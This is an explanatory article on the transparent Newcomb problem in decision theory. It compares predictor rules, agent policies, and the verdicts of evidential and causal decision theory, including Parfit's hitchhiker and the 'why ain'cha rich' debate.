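# The transparent Newcomb problem and observations that an agent's own policy rules out

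## What is the transparent Newcomb problem?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose among its options. A predictor either puts a large sum of money in a box or leaves the box empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. The agent then sees what is in the box before choosing. The transparent problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which the agent chooses without looking.

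### The original problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the original Newcomb problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a 99 per cent success rate. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does can change what is in box B.

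The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the case as a clash between two standard principles. Dominance favours an act that turns out better whatever the state of the world. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, whether box B is full or empty, so dominance favours taking both. The principle of maximizing expected utility favours the act with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Since the predictor rarely errs, people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million and people who take both with $1,000, which seems to favour taking one.

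In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives an argument for taking both boxes that bears directly on the transparent version. Suppose a friend has seen inside box B and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice in advance and might as well follow it. One-boxers usually reply by asking why two-boxers are poor if they are so clever. David Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich* that two-boxers never had a million to choose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

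### Acts, policies and theories of choice

An act is something the agent can do when it chooses, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every observation the agent might make. In the original problem the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a policy. When box B is visible, there are two possible observations and two acts for each, which gives four policies. In the shorthand for these policies, the number of boxes taken when B is empty comes first, so 2/1 means taking two boxes if B is empty and one if B is full.

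The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. The conditional probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that X and Y both hold, divided by the probability of Y. If it rains on three days in ten, and is both rainy and windy on one day in ten, the probability of wind given rain is one third. The division is defined only if the probability of Y is above zero. An agent updates on an observation by replacing its prior with probabilities conditional on that observation.

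Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and here it can simply be dollars. The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(outcome | a, observation) · U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that might follow. An act scores well, in other words, if learning that one had performed it would be good news. Schwarz works the original problem through with an agent who is 95 per cent confident of finding the million if it takes one box and 5 per cent confident if it takes both (his amounts are in pounds). One box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Two boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT recommends one box by a wide margin.

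Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause, and holds fixed the probability of everything the act does not influence. The contents of box B are already settled, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. The two theories agree in most decisions. In Schwarz's example, a student is 90 per cent confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. If studying causes the better result as well as indicating it, as is ordinarily assumed, both theories can give passing more weight when evaluating studying. The theories disagree in Newcomb's problem because taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full but does not cause it to be full.

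Both theories, in their usual form, apply after the agent has updated on what it has seen. An updateless procedure skips this update and evaluates choices with the prior, as though the agent had not yet looked. This combines naturally with choosing a policy, because an agent that has not yet looked can ask what it would be best to do for each thing it might see. The agent still knows what it has seen and uses that knowledge to find which part of its policy applies.

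### Making box B visible

In the transparent version, box B is see-through too. The amounts are the same, and the predictor has again made its prediction and left before the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares use what can be called the full-box rule, as does Arbital's explanatory entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*. Under this rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full.

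The rule is phrased oddly because, as Arbital points out, no predictor can apply a simpler rule to every possible agent. The simpler rule would fill box B if and only if the agent is in fact going to take one box. Consider an agent with policy 1/2, which takes one box if B is empty and both if B is full. If the predictor fills B, this agent takes both boxes, so B should have been empty. If the predictor leaves B empty, the agent takes one box, so B should have been full. For a 2/1 agent, which takes both boxes if B is empty and one if B is full, filling B and leaving it empty both satisfy the simpler rule, so the rule doesn't determine which the predictor should do.

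The full-box rule avoids both difficulties because the predictor only has to predict what the agent would do in front of a full box, and each of the four policies specifies this. The predictor must make this prediction even when it then leaves the box empty and the agent never sees a full one. A companion version of the problem uses an empty-box rule, which depends on what the agent would do in front of an empty box.

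An agent that finds the box full knows that it will get $1,000,000 by taking that box alone and $1,001,000 by taking both, so Schwarz's friend could tell it nothing new. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for taking one box, but they acknowledge that most people who consider the case say it is rational to take both. Here EDT agrees with CDT in recommending both. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also holds that taking both is rational, while granting that nearly all one-boxers end up with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand.

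### Where the case comes from

The idea of letting the agent learn the contents first is almost as old as the published debate. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), which set out the contrast between causal and evidential reasoning, includes a variant in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). The box is still opaque, but when the subject makes that decision, they know as much as someone who could see through it.

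Greene adapts James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist deposits $1 million in your bank account if he thinks you will refuse an offer of $1,000. In Greene's version, the psychologist tells you whether he has made the deposit before you answer. This is the simpler rule again, since the deposit depends on whether you will refuse, not on whether you would refuse on hearing good news. The rule works well enough for people who would give the same answer either way, but it fails for a contrarian with the 1/2 policy. The word "transparency" can also mislead, since Greene notes that David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome use it to mean that others can predict the agent, whatever the agent can see.

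Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher tries to reconcile a mechanical, perhaps deterministic universe with consciousness and genuine choice, using Newcomb's problem as one of his main examples. He later defended his version on the forum LessWrong, where another participant had objected that the problem is ill-defined for an agent that mirrors the predictor, taking one box if it finds the million and two if it does not. Drescher answered that his predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the million or, equivalently, what the agent's source code returns when it receives a full box as input. The predictor need not forecast what the agent does "for real".

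That formulation treats the agent as a function from observations to acts, and updateless decision theory started from the same idea. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced the theory, Wei Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output Y. Seeing a full box is then one possible value of X. Dai and Drescher later discussed a modified transparent-box case in which the contents depended on the predictor's result and the output of a separate computation. Dai represented the situation as a program that calls S with the input "box contains $1M".

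Drescher admired the construction but doubted that it settled much by itself. The same S may appear in several places in such a program, once for the agent and once for the predictor's model of it, and whoever writes the program has to decide that these are the same S. Drescher worried that several programs might fit one verbal description of a problem equally well and still lead to different recommendations. Dai answered that an agent would consider all possible programs and check which of them call it with the inputs it actually has. In the same exchange, someone objected to Drescher that the million is already visible, so taking both boxes cannot lose it. He replied that this does not follow if the box, though in fact full, would probably have been empty had the agent been going to take both. Much of the later disagreement is about whether an agent should base its decision on such counterfactuals,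 which EDT does not use because it works with conditional probabilities alone.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story by Derek Parfit has the same structure, but people tend to react to it in the opposite way. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver arrives. The driver will take the agent to the city only if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the payment once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set the loss from being left to die at the equivalent of $1,000,000. Should the agent pay after reaching the city?

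The driver plays the same role as the predictor. She tries to predict whether the agent would pay once it was in the city, just as the predictor tries to predict whether the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw that box B was full. If the driver expects the agent to pay, she rescues it, as the predictor provides the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000. The agent then sees that it is safe in the city or, in the other problem, that box B is full. In both cases the large benefit is already secure, and giving up $1,000 does nothing to bring it about.

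The payoffs also match. If being left in the desert is worth zero, reaching the city and keeping the money is worth $1,000,000, and reaching it and paying is worth $999,000. In the transparent problem, an agent that finds box B empty and takes both boxes gets $1,000, one that finds it full and takes both gets $1,001,000, and one that finds it full and takes only box B gets $1,000,000. Each figure is $1,000 higher than its counterpart, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best. One small difference is that an agent facing an empty box B can still decline the $1,000 in box A, whereas the stranded hitchhiker has nothing left to decide. This doesn't affect the comparison, because under the full-box rule the predictor ignores what the agent would do with an empty box. According to Arbital, no known decision theory treats the two problems as different.

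Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers still think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent with two full boxes should take both. They suggest that the vivid image in the box story is the money left behind, while in the hitchhiker story it is death in the desert, or that refusing to pay looks like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems fair, but if gratitude explains why people would pay the driver, then the hitchhiker story also lends less support to one-boxing than it first appears to.

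### An observation that the agent's own policy excludes

In the transparent problem, the contents of box B are evidence about the agent itself. Arbital illustrates this with an agent that has until evening to choose and resolves to take only box B if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. If the agent finds box B full, it can infer that the predictor expects the index to rise and buy call options before acting on its resolution.

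The inference is only as reliable as the predictor. Arbital's predictor has been right a couple of dozen times but might be wrong next time, so an agent about to take both boxes can see a full box B and conclude that the predictor has made its first mistake. The entry allows for error to avoid the "distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility". Other versions of the case do raise this problem. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, for example, stipulates a perfect predictor.

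If the predictor never errs, then under the full-box rule an agent committed to taking one box on seeing B full will always find it full, and an agent committed to taking both will always find it empty. This causes a problem when an agent sees B full and tries to work out what taking both would be worth. Given a policy of taking both, the probability of seeing B full is zero, so the ratio that defines conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. Yet the predictor had to know what the agent would do on seeing B full before it could prepare the box.

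## Which observations does each policy make impossible?

When the predictor never errs, an agent's policy determines what the agent will find in box B. Under the full-box rule, the predictor decides whether to fill B by predicting what the agent would do in front of a full box, and under the empty-box rule, by predicting what the agent would do in front of an empty one. The act the policy prescribes for the resulting contents then determines the payment.

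An agent with policy 1/2 takes one box if B is empty and both if B is full. Under the full-box rule, the predictor foresees that this agent would take both boxes on seeing B full, so it leaves B empty. The agent finds B empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor foresees that the agent would take one box on seeing B empty, so it fills B. The agent finds the million, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This policy is the worst of the four under the full-box rule and the best under the empty-box rule.

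| Policy | Full-box rule: agent sees | Agent gets | Ruled-out observation | Empty-box rule: agent sees | Agent gets | Ruled-out observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | B full | $1,000,000 | B empty | B full | $1,000,000 | B empty |
| 1/2 | B empty | $0 | B full | B full | $1,001,000 | B empty |
| 2/1 | B full | $1,000,000 | B empty | B empty | $1,000 | B full |
| 2/2 | B empty | $1,000 | B full | B empty | $1,000 | B full |

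Each policy makes one observation certain and rules out the other. A 1/1 agent always finds B full and a 2/2 agent always finds it empty, whichever rule the predictor follows. For 1/2 and 2/1 agents, the ruled-out observation depends on the predictor's rule. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 2/1 agent a conformist and the 1/2 agent a rebel. The conformist does what the box's contents suggest the predictor expected, and the rebel does the opposite.

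### The tie under the full-box rule

Policies 1/1 and 2/1 both earn $1,000,000 under the full-box rule, and no policy earns more. They differ only in what the agent would do if it saw an empty box. An agent with either policy never sees one, and the predictor ignores that part of the policy when deciding whether to fill B. The difference therefore can't affect the payment, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

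An agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full will actually find B empty, so what it does with an empty box does matter. It gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes and nothing if it takes only B. Under the full-box rule, therefore, planning to take both boxes when B is empty never loses money and sometimes gains $1,000. That is some reason to prefer 2/1 to 1/1, and if the predictor occasionally erred, 2/1 would have the higher expected payoff. With a perfect predictor, the two policies have exactly equal expected payoffs, so ranking policies by expected payoff alone does not determine what the agent should do with an empty box.

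No policy earns $1,001,000 under this rule. To get that much, an agent would have to take both boxes when B is full, and the predictor fills B only for agents that would not. The agents that win $1,000,000, those with policy 1/1 or 2/1, see both boxes full and leave the $1,000 behind.

### A winning act that the agent never performs

Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills B for agents that would leave the $1,000 if they saw B empty. An agent that did this would get nothing, but a perfect predictor never puts such an agent in front of an empty box. The agent finds B full and can take both boxes, because the rule sets no condition on what it does then. This is why 1/2 brings $1,000 more than 1/1. The agent gets the million because of what it would do after an observation that its own policy rules out, much as a threat can deter without being carried out.

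This rule also produces a tie, but between the two worst policies. Agents with 2/1 and 2/2 both find B empty and take the $1,000, so what they would have done with a full box makes no difference.

A 2/2 agent can raise its payment by changing just one of its two acts, but which one depends on the rule. Under the full-box rule, it must switch to taking one box when B is full. Its payment then rises from $1,000 to $1,000,000, and it carries out the new act every time it plays. Under the empty-box rule, it must switch to taking one box when B is empty. Its payment then rises from $1,000 to $1,001,000, even though it never carries out the new act.

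Acts that nobody performs also matter under the full-box rule, but there they explain why agents lose. A 2/2 agent finds B empty because it would have taken both boxes if B had been full, though it never sees B full. Someone who objects to the empty-box rule because it rewards an agent for a merely hypothetical act should therefore have some doubts about the full-box rule, which penalizes an agent for one.

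The comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker holds only for the full-box rule. To match the empty-box rule, the driver would have to base her decision on what the agent would do if left in the desert.

### Why the predictor cannot simply ask whether the agent will take one box

Both rules refer to a hypothetical observation. The simpler, unconditional rule fills B if and only if the agent will in fact take one box, and symbols show why it breaks down for some agents. Write c for the contents of box B and π(c) for the number of boxes the agent takes on seeing c. The unconditional rule is

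c = full if and only if π(c) = 1.

Here c appears on both sides of the equation, so the predictor has to solve for it. The equation has one solution for a 1/1 agent ("full"), one for a 2/2 agent ("empty"), two for a 2/1 agent, and none for a 1/2 agent.

The two conditional rules avoid the problem by fixing the observation on the right-hand side:

Full-box rule: c = full if and only if π(full) = 1.

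Empty-box rule: c = full if and only if π(empty) = 1.

The right-hand side no longer depends on what the predictor puts in the box, so every policy gives exactly one answer.

More computing power would not fix the unconditional rule, because the contents of a transparent box reveal the forecast and a 1/2 agent does the opposite of what is forecast. Alan Turing used a similar construction, a program that consults a forecast of its own behaviour and then does the opposite, to prove that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The agent cannot do this in the original Newcomb problem, because the opaque box B hides the forecast.

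*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a procedure that comes close to the unconditional rule. The predictor tests the agent's response to one state of box B. The response fits if the agent takes one box when B is full or both when B is empty. If it fits, the predictor puts the real box in that state. Otherwise it tests the other state. This works for 1/1 and 2/2 agents. A 2/1 agent finds B full if the predictor tests the full box first and empty if it tests the empty box first, so the order of the tests is worth $999,000 to it. A 1/2 agent fails both tests, so the predictor needs a default. This agent would get $1,001,000 if the default is to fill B and nothing if the default is to leave it empty.

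Under the unconditional rule, an agent that cares only about spiting the predictor could adopt 1/2 and make every prediction false. This makes the unconditional rule incoherent, and people in online discussions sometimes argue that it makes the whole transparent problem incoherent. The objection fails under the full-box rule, because the predictor correctly foresees that the agent would take both boxes if B were full. It therefore leaves B empty, and the agent only hurts itself. The agent may then take only the empty box and announce that a one-boxer has gone unrewarded, but this doesn't show that the predictor made a mistake, because its prediction was about a full box.

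### Which predictions anyone can check

An observer can directly check a prediction only when the agent sees the state of box B that the prediction was about. Under the full-box rule, those are the games in which B is full. In Arbital's version, the predictor's good record is that everyone who has seen B full has taken only that box. Some people who found B empty have been indignant. According to the entry, the predictor's accuracy in the cases that can be tested suggests that they are probably wrong about what they would have done if B had been full.

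That inference requires more than a good record with full boxes. A cautious predictor could fill B only for the most obvious one-boxers and leave it empty for many others who would also have declined the $1,000. Everyone who saw a full box would take only that box, so the record with full boxes would contain no errors, but some of the indignant people who found B empty would be right. Stipulating a perfect predictor rules this out, because such a predictor is also correct about the people who find B empty.

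Drescher, whose version of the problem uses the full-box rule, described a predictor error of this hidden kind. Suppose an agent would take only B if it saw that B was full, but the predictor leaves B empty and the agent sensibly takes both boxes. Someone using the unconditional rule would count this as a correct prediction, since the agent took both boxes and B was empty. Drescher counted it as an error, because the agent would have taken only B if B had been full.

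Under the empty-box rule, the prediction can be checked only when B is empty, and with a perfect predictor everyone who sees an empty box takes both. The predictor is right even about a 1/2 agent that leaves with $1,001,000, because that agent would have taken one box if B had been empty.

### Rules that use both answers

A predictor can also consider what the agent would do in both situations. Abram Demski lists several such variants in a footnote to *Coherent Care*, an essay that argues for taking updateless decision theory seriously. In one, the predictor fills B only if the agent would take one box whether B was full or empty. Only policy 1/1 then brings $1,000,000, while 2/1 and 2/2 bring $1,000 and 1/2 brings nothing. To get the million, an agent must be willing to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, as under the empty-box rule, and must actually leave it beside a full one, as under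 the full-box rule.

A more lenient predictor could fill B if the agent would take one box in at least one of the two situations. Only 2/2 agents would then find B empty, and 1/2 would again be the best policy, with $1,001,000. The strict and lenient predictors differ only in how they treat agents whose choice depends on whether B is full, but this difference changes which policy is best.

In another of Demski's variants, the predictor averages the two answers and uses the result as the probability of filling B. With equal weights, 1/2 and 2/1 agents each find B full half the time. The 1/2 agent gets $1,001,000 or nothing and the 2/1 agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, so each averages $500,500. A 1/1 agent still gets $1,000,000 every time. The predictor makes no mistakes about the agent, but neither 1/2 nor 2/1 rules out any observation, because whether B is full now depends partly on chance.

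If the two answers have unequal weights, policy 1/1 is still the sole best policy as long as w, the weight on the answer for a full box, is above 1/1,001 and below 1. The predictor fills B for a 1/2 agent with probability 1 − w, so that agent expects (1 − w) × $1,001,000. This exceeds the $1,000,000 from 1/1 only if w is below 1/1,001. At w = 1 the variant becomes the full-box rule, and 2/1 does as well as 1/1.

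Demski remarks that the differences between such variants don't matter much on most theories he knows of. That is true of an agent that looks into the boxes and then compares the sums, since it takes both boxes under every variant. But the differences matter a great deal for an agent that chooses a policy. When B is full, the best policy takes only B under the full-box rule and both boxes under the empty-box rule.

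### How mixing the rules produces disputes

Demski's main example in *Coherent Care* shows how easily the rules get mixed up. The small box always contains money. The predictor uses the full-box rule, so it fills the large box if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. But when Demski explains the updateless recommendation, he argues that it is better to be an agent that would leave the small box even when the large box is empty, because such an agent will in fact see a full box.

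Demski's reasoning fails under the rule he states. The 1/1 and 1/2 agents would both leave the small box if the large one were empty, but only the 1/1 agent finds the large box full. The 1/2 agent finds it empty and gets nothing. The 1/1 agent gets its money because it would leave the small box when the large one is full. Demski's explanation would be correct under the empty-box rule, where both agents find a full box.

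A commenter on the essay quoted the example as ending with the large box empty and objected that the agent should then obviously take both boxes, since it is "off the path of prediction". The commenter recommended taking one box when both contain money and both boxes when only the small one does, which is policy 2/1. (The example now ends with the large box full, although the analysis after it still discusses an empty one, so Demski presumably changed the wording.)

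For the rule in the example, the commenter is right that taking both boxes when the large one is empty does no harm. But it doesn't help if the predictor is perfect, because a 2/1 agent never sees an empty box and so does only as well as a 1/1 agent. The commenter's case is stronger if the predictor sometimes errs, since an agent that would leave the small box may then find the large one empty. Under the empty-box rule with the standard amounts, however, a 2/1 agent, which follows the same advice, would get only $1,000, while a 1/1 agent would get $1,000,000 and a 1/2 agent $1,001,000.

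The mix-up matters less for Demski's further claim that an agent "who takes one box" cannot consistently face an empty one, which he uses in a broader argument about what makes a decision problem a fair test. If he means an agent that would take one box whatever it saw, the claim holds under both rules. For a 2/1 agent, it holds under the full-box rule but not under the empty-box rule, where such an agent always sees an empty box.

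## What does evidential decision theory recommend once the full box is seen?

### When the predictor sometimes errs

Suppose a noisy predictor follows the full-box rule and errs with probability ε = 1 per cent. Once an agent has seen $1,000,000 in box B, neither act is evidence about whether the money is there. EDT therefore values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only B at $1,000,000, so it recommends taking both. If the agent sees that B is empty, the values are $1,000 and $0, and EDT again recommends taking both. An agent that applies EDT to single acts after looking therefore has policy 2/2.

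Taking both boxes is still evidence about the predictor. Suppose that before looking, the agent thought it was equally likely to take only box B or both boxes if it saw B full. Seeing B full raises its confidence that it will take only B to 99 per cent, because the predictor fills the box for 99 in 100 agents that would take only B and for only 1 in 100 that would take both. If the agent then takes both, it concludes, like the agent in Arbital's example, that the predictor was wrong about it, not that it misperceived the box. The predictor's mistake doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, so it doesn't lower the value of taking both. It also doesn't matter that the agent thought this act unlikely, because EDT compares how good the news of each act would be, regardless of how surprising it is.

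This verdict depends on the agent trusting its eyesight. Suppose that it occasionally sees an empty box as full. If it takes both boxes after seeing B full, either the predictor or its eyesight has failed, and the better the predictor, the more likely it is that the eyesight failed. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT switches to taking only B once the chance of mistaking an empty box for a full one exceeds about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, if the agent sees B full and takes both boxes, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the million isn't there, an expected loss of about $1,000, which cancels the $1,000 gained from box A.

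### When the predictor never errs

With a perfect predictor, the event "B is full and the agent takes both boxes" has probability zero. Probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so EDT assigns no value to taking both. Taking only B is still worth $1,000,000, but the two options cannot be compared.

If EDT told the agent to choose whichever act has a defined expected value, it would recommend taking only box B, but for a bad reason. Under this rule, an agent should do whatever it is already certain of doing, and an agent that updates on seeing B full becomes certain that it will take only B. An agent that was certain it would burn its winnings also could not find fault with burning them, because keeping them would have no expected value to compare.

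The difficulty can also arise without a predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. Given an accurate enough description of both, every act the agent will not perform has probability zero, so EDT cannot evaluate the alternatives. In the transparent problem, by contrast, the agent can start out completely uncertain about what it will do. Each observation and each act then has a positive probability, and the difficulty comes only from the combination of seeing a full box and taking both boxes.

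A common remedy is to add a little noise, as Arbital does. If the predictor has any nonzero error rate, taking both boxes after seeing B full is worth exactly $1,001,000. But EDT's recommendation depends on where the noise is added. If the predictor is perfect and the agent's eyesight is slightly unreliable, an agent that sees B full and takes both boxes should conclude that B is empty. Taking both is then worth only $1,000, and EDT recommends taking one.

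Soares and Fallenstein give another reason to distrust the remedy. They imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a suboptimal act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent should believe that something has damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. EDT may therefore rank the best act below the suboptimal one. The probabilities are all well defined, but they reflect what might make the agent perform the act, which has no bearing on whether the act is good. The same could happen in front of a full box B if only malfunctioning agents took both boxes. EDT might then recommend leaving the $1,000 because taking it would be a sign of damage.

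### A change of preference that the agent can foresee

When box B is opaque, EDT prefers one box. Once the agent knows what B holds, EDT prefers both, whatever the contents turn out to be. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats this reversal as a defect in the theory. In his example, a woman called Mary faces an opaque box that may hold $10 and another box that certainly holds $1, with a predictor that is 90 per cent reliable. She types her choice into a computer and then sees the contents before anyone pays her. Beforehand, taking the opaque box alone is worth $9 to her and taking both is worth $2. If she then sees that the opaque box is empty, the values become $0 and $1, and if she sees $10 in it, they become $10 and $11. Either way, she will wish she had typed "both", and she knows this when she types "one". (Arntzenius assumes that she isn't quite certain afterwards which choice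 she typed, so that both values still make sense.)

He argues that you should not expect merely learning something to change how desirable you find an act. If a friend shares your beliefs and values, learns more than you know, and may tell you only what to do, surely you should take the friend's advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as this friend. An evidentialist can answer that people who take such advice in Newcomb's problem mostly find the opaque box empty, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts that reason for taking one box.

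EDT's recommendation reverses because it weights each act's possible payoffs by the probability of the contents given that act, and looking changes those probabilities. Before Mary looks, the probability that the $10 is there is 90 per cent if she takes one box and 10 per cent if she takes both. Once she looks, she is certain of the contents whichever act she considers, so one-boxing loses its advantage. CDT uses the same probabilities for both acts from the start, so it recommends taking both whether or not she looks.

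### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In the original problem, one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price that turns this question into an argument against CDT. They argue that CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option, since everyone can see in advance that one-boxers will receive more on average.

The same argument counts against EDT in the transparent problem. EDT recommends policy 2/2 when each act is evaluated separately. Suppose that 10,000 agents with this policy and 10,000 agents with policy 2/1 face a predictor that follows the full-box rule and errs exactly 1 per cent of the time.

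| Policy | Agents that see B full | Each gets | Agents that see B empty | Each gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/2 | 100 | $1,001,000 | 9,900 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 2/1 | 9,900 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. According to *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), Gibbard and Harper used their version to show that the argument would support apparently crazy theories, so evidentialists should doubt it too. Arntzenius calls people who see the million and still take one box "insane", and he thinks their wealth hardly shows that they are more rational. Arbital treats the wealth as relevant and concludes that EDT has no special claim to be the theory whose followers end up rich.

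Arntzenius also describes a case in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Whether she is told she will win or lose, betting on the Red Sox has the better payoff. An evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist who ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

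### Comparing agents with the same evidence

Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the baseball example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the returns over an inappropriate population of acts. Ahmed makes a related point about the transparent problem in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Schwarz discusses in the blog post *Why Ain'cha Rich*. Ahmed holds that an outcome is foreseeable, in the relevant sense, only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence it has when it chooses. An agent that sees an empty box B cannot foresee getting a million, whatever it does, so we should compare agents that have seen the same thing.

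In the table, agents that see B full get $1,000 more if they take both boxes than if they take one. Agents that see B empty all take both and get the same amount. So 2/2 agents never do worse than 2/1 agents with the same evidence, and they are poorer overall only because far more of them see an empty box. But in the original problem, all the agents have the same evidence when they choose, and the one-boxers are richer. This reply therefore lets Ahmed keep the argument against CDT while rejecting the argument against EDT.

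Schwarz replies that this begs the question. Judging a decision rule by the payoff an agent should expect, given its evidence and its act, amounts to judging the rule by whether it agrees with EDT. Causal decision theorists would instead compare agents whose circumstances match in every relevant respect outside their control, including the box's contents. On that comparison, two-boxers win in the original problem as well. Supporters of functional decision theory would compare everyone who faces the same general kind of problem, whatever they see, and one-boxers would then win in both versions. Schwarz finds no neutral argument for any of these comparisons, including his own.

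Evidential and causal decision theory give the same recommendation in the transparent problem, because the agent already knows what is in the box. An evidentialist who ends up poor there can say that the million was never available, which is the same excuse that a causalist who ends up poor in the original problem can give. The evidentialist then has to explain why this excuse is good only when the agent knows that the million isn't there. Ahmed's emphasis on the agent's evidence is an answer only for someone who already thinks that unknown facts about the box should not be held fixed.

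The problem for Ahmed's reply is worse if the predictor is perfect. No agent that would take both boxes ever sees B full, so there are no two-boxers to compare with the one-boxers who do. An evidentialist who replies that a two-boxer would have got $1,001,000 is making a counterfactual judgement, and Ahmed criticizes causalists for relying on such judgements against the statistics.

Weatherson doubts that evidentialists can use the argument. In his game, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. EDT and a version of CDT proposed by Dmitri Gallow both recommend "up" after heads, but their recommendations differ after tails. With Weatherson's payoffs, players who follow EDT earn 42 units on average, and those who follow Gallow's theory earn 127. Most of that difference comes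 from a payoff of 400 that is available only after heads. If that payoff were positive but below 60, players who follow EDT would earn more on average, even though nothing would have changed after tails, where the theories disagree. Weatherson argues that average wealth shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT is supposed to identify the best choice now, so its defenders cannot consistently appeal to average wealth.

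### What an evidentialist would pay for a commitment

Before it looks, an EDT agent can see that it would be better off if it could not follow EDT later. With ε = 1 per cent, being committed to taking only B if B is full has an expected value of $990,010, and remaining free has an expected value of $11,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,010 for the commitment. For other error rates, the highest price is

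$999,000 − $1,999,000 × ε,

which stays positive as long as the predictor does slightly better than chance. Once the agent sees B full, its preference reverses, and it would pay up to $1,000 to be released.

The commitment helps only if the predictor takes it into account, but it need not come before the prediction. An EDT agent that has not yet looked will still want to commit after the predictor has left, because committing is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. A CDT agent wants to commit only if doing so can still influence the prediction. Meacham illustrates the difference with a version of the original problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. No commitment can then affect the contents, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even to an agent that can bind itself.

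Meacham distinguishes binding oneself from having strong willpower. An agent that can bind itself has an extra option, which leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, while a strong-willed agent carries out whatever it plans. Willpower would not help an agent that always follows EDT, because carrying out a plan to leave the $1,000 would mean departing from EDT when the time came. In Meacham's version of the transparent case, the agent gets the million only if it binds itself to take one box whatever it sees, which is more than the full-box rule requires. He excludes agents that would take one box if the box is empty and both if it is full (policy 1/2), because no prediction about them would be correct, and he supposes that the predictor leaves the box empty for agents that would do the reverse (policy 2/1).

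Meacham examines a principle, drawn from earlier work by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. If the principle is right, the transparent problem doesn't count against EDT, because an evidentialist who could bind herself would end up rich. The original problem would still count against CDT. Meacham ultimately rejects the principle, as does Wells in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Wells points out that adding an option changes the decision problem, so good advice in the new problem does not excuse bad advice in the old one.

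Both philosophers also observe that EDT does not always recommend itself. In this case, an agent that uses EDT to choose which decision rule to follow will choose a different rule. The agent expects only to learn what is in a box and to respond as EDT recommends. Its choice would be unremarkable if it expected to forget something, change its values or give in to temptation. This seems a more serious problem for EDT than the fact that its followers end up poor. The comparison uses the agent's own prior and EDT's own standard of value, so an evidentialist cannot object that the wrong population was chosen.

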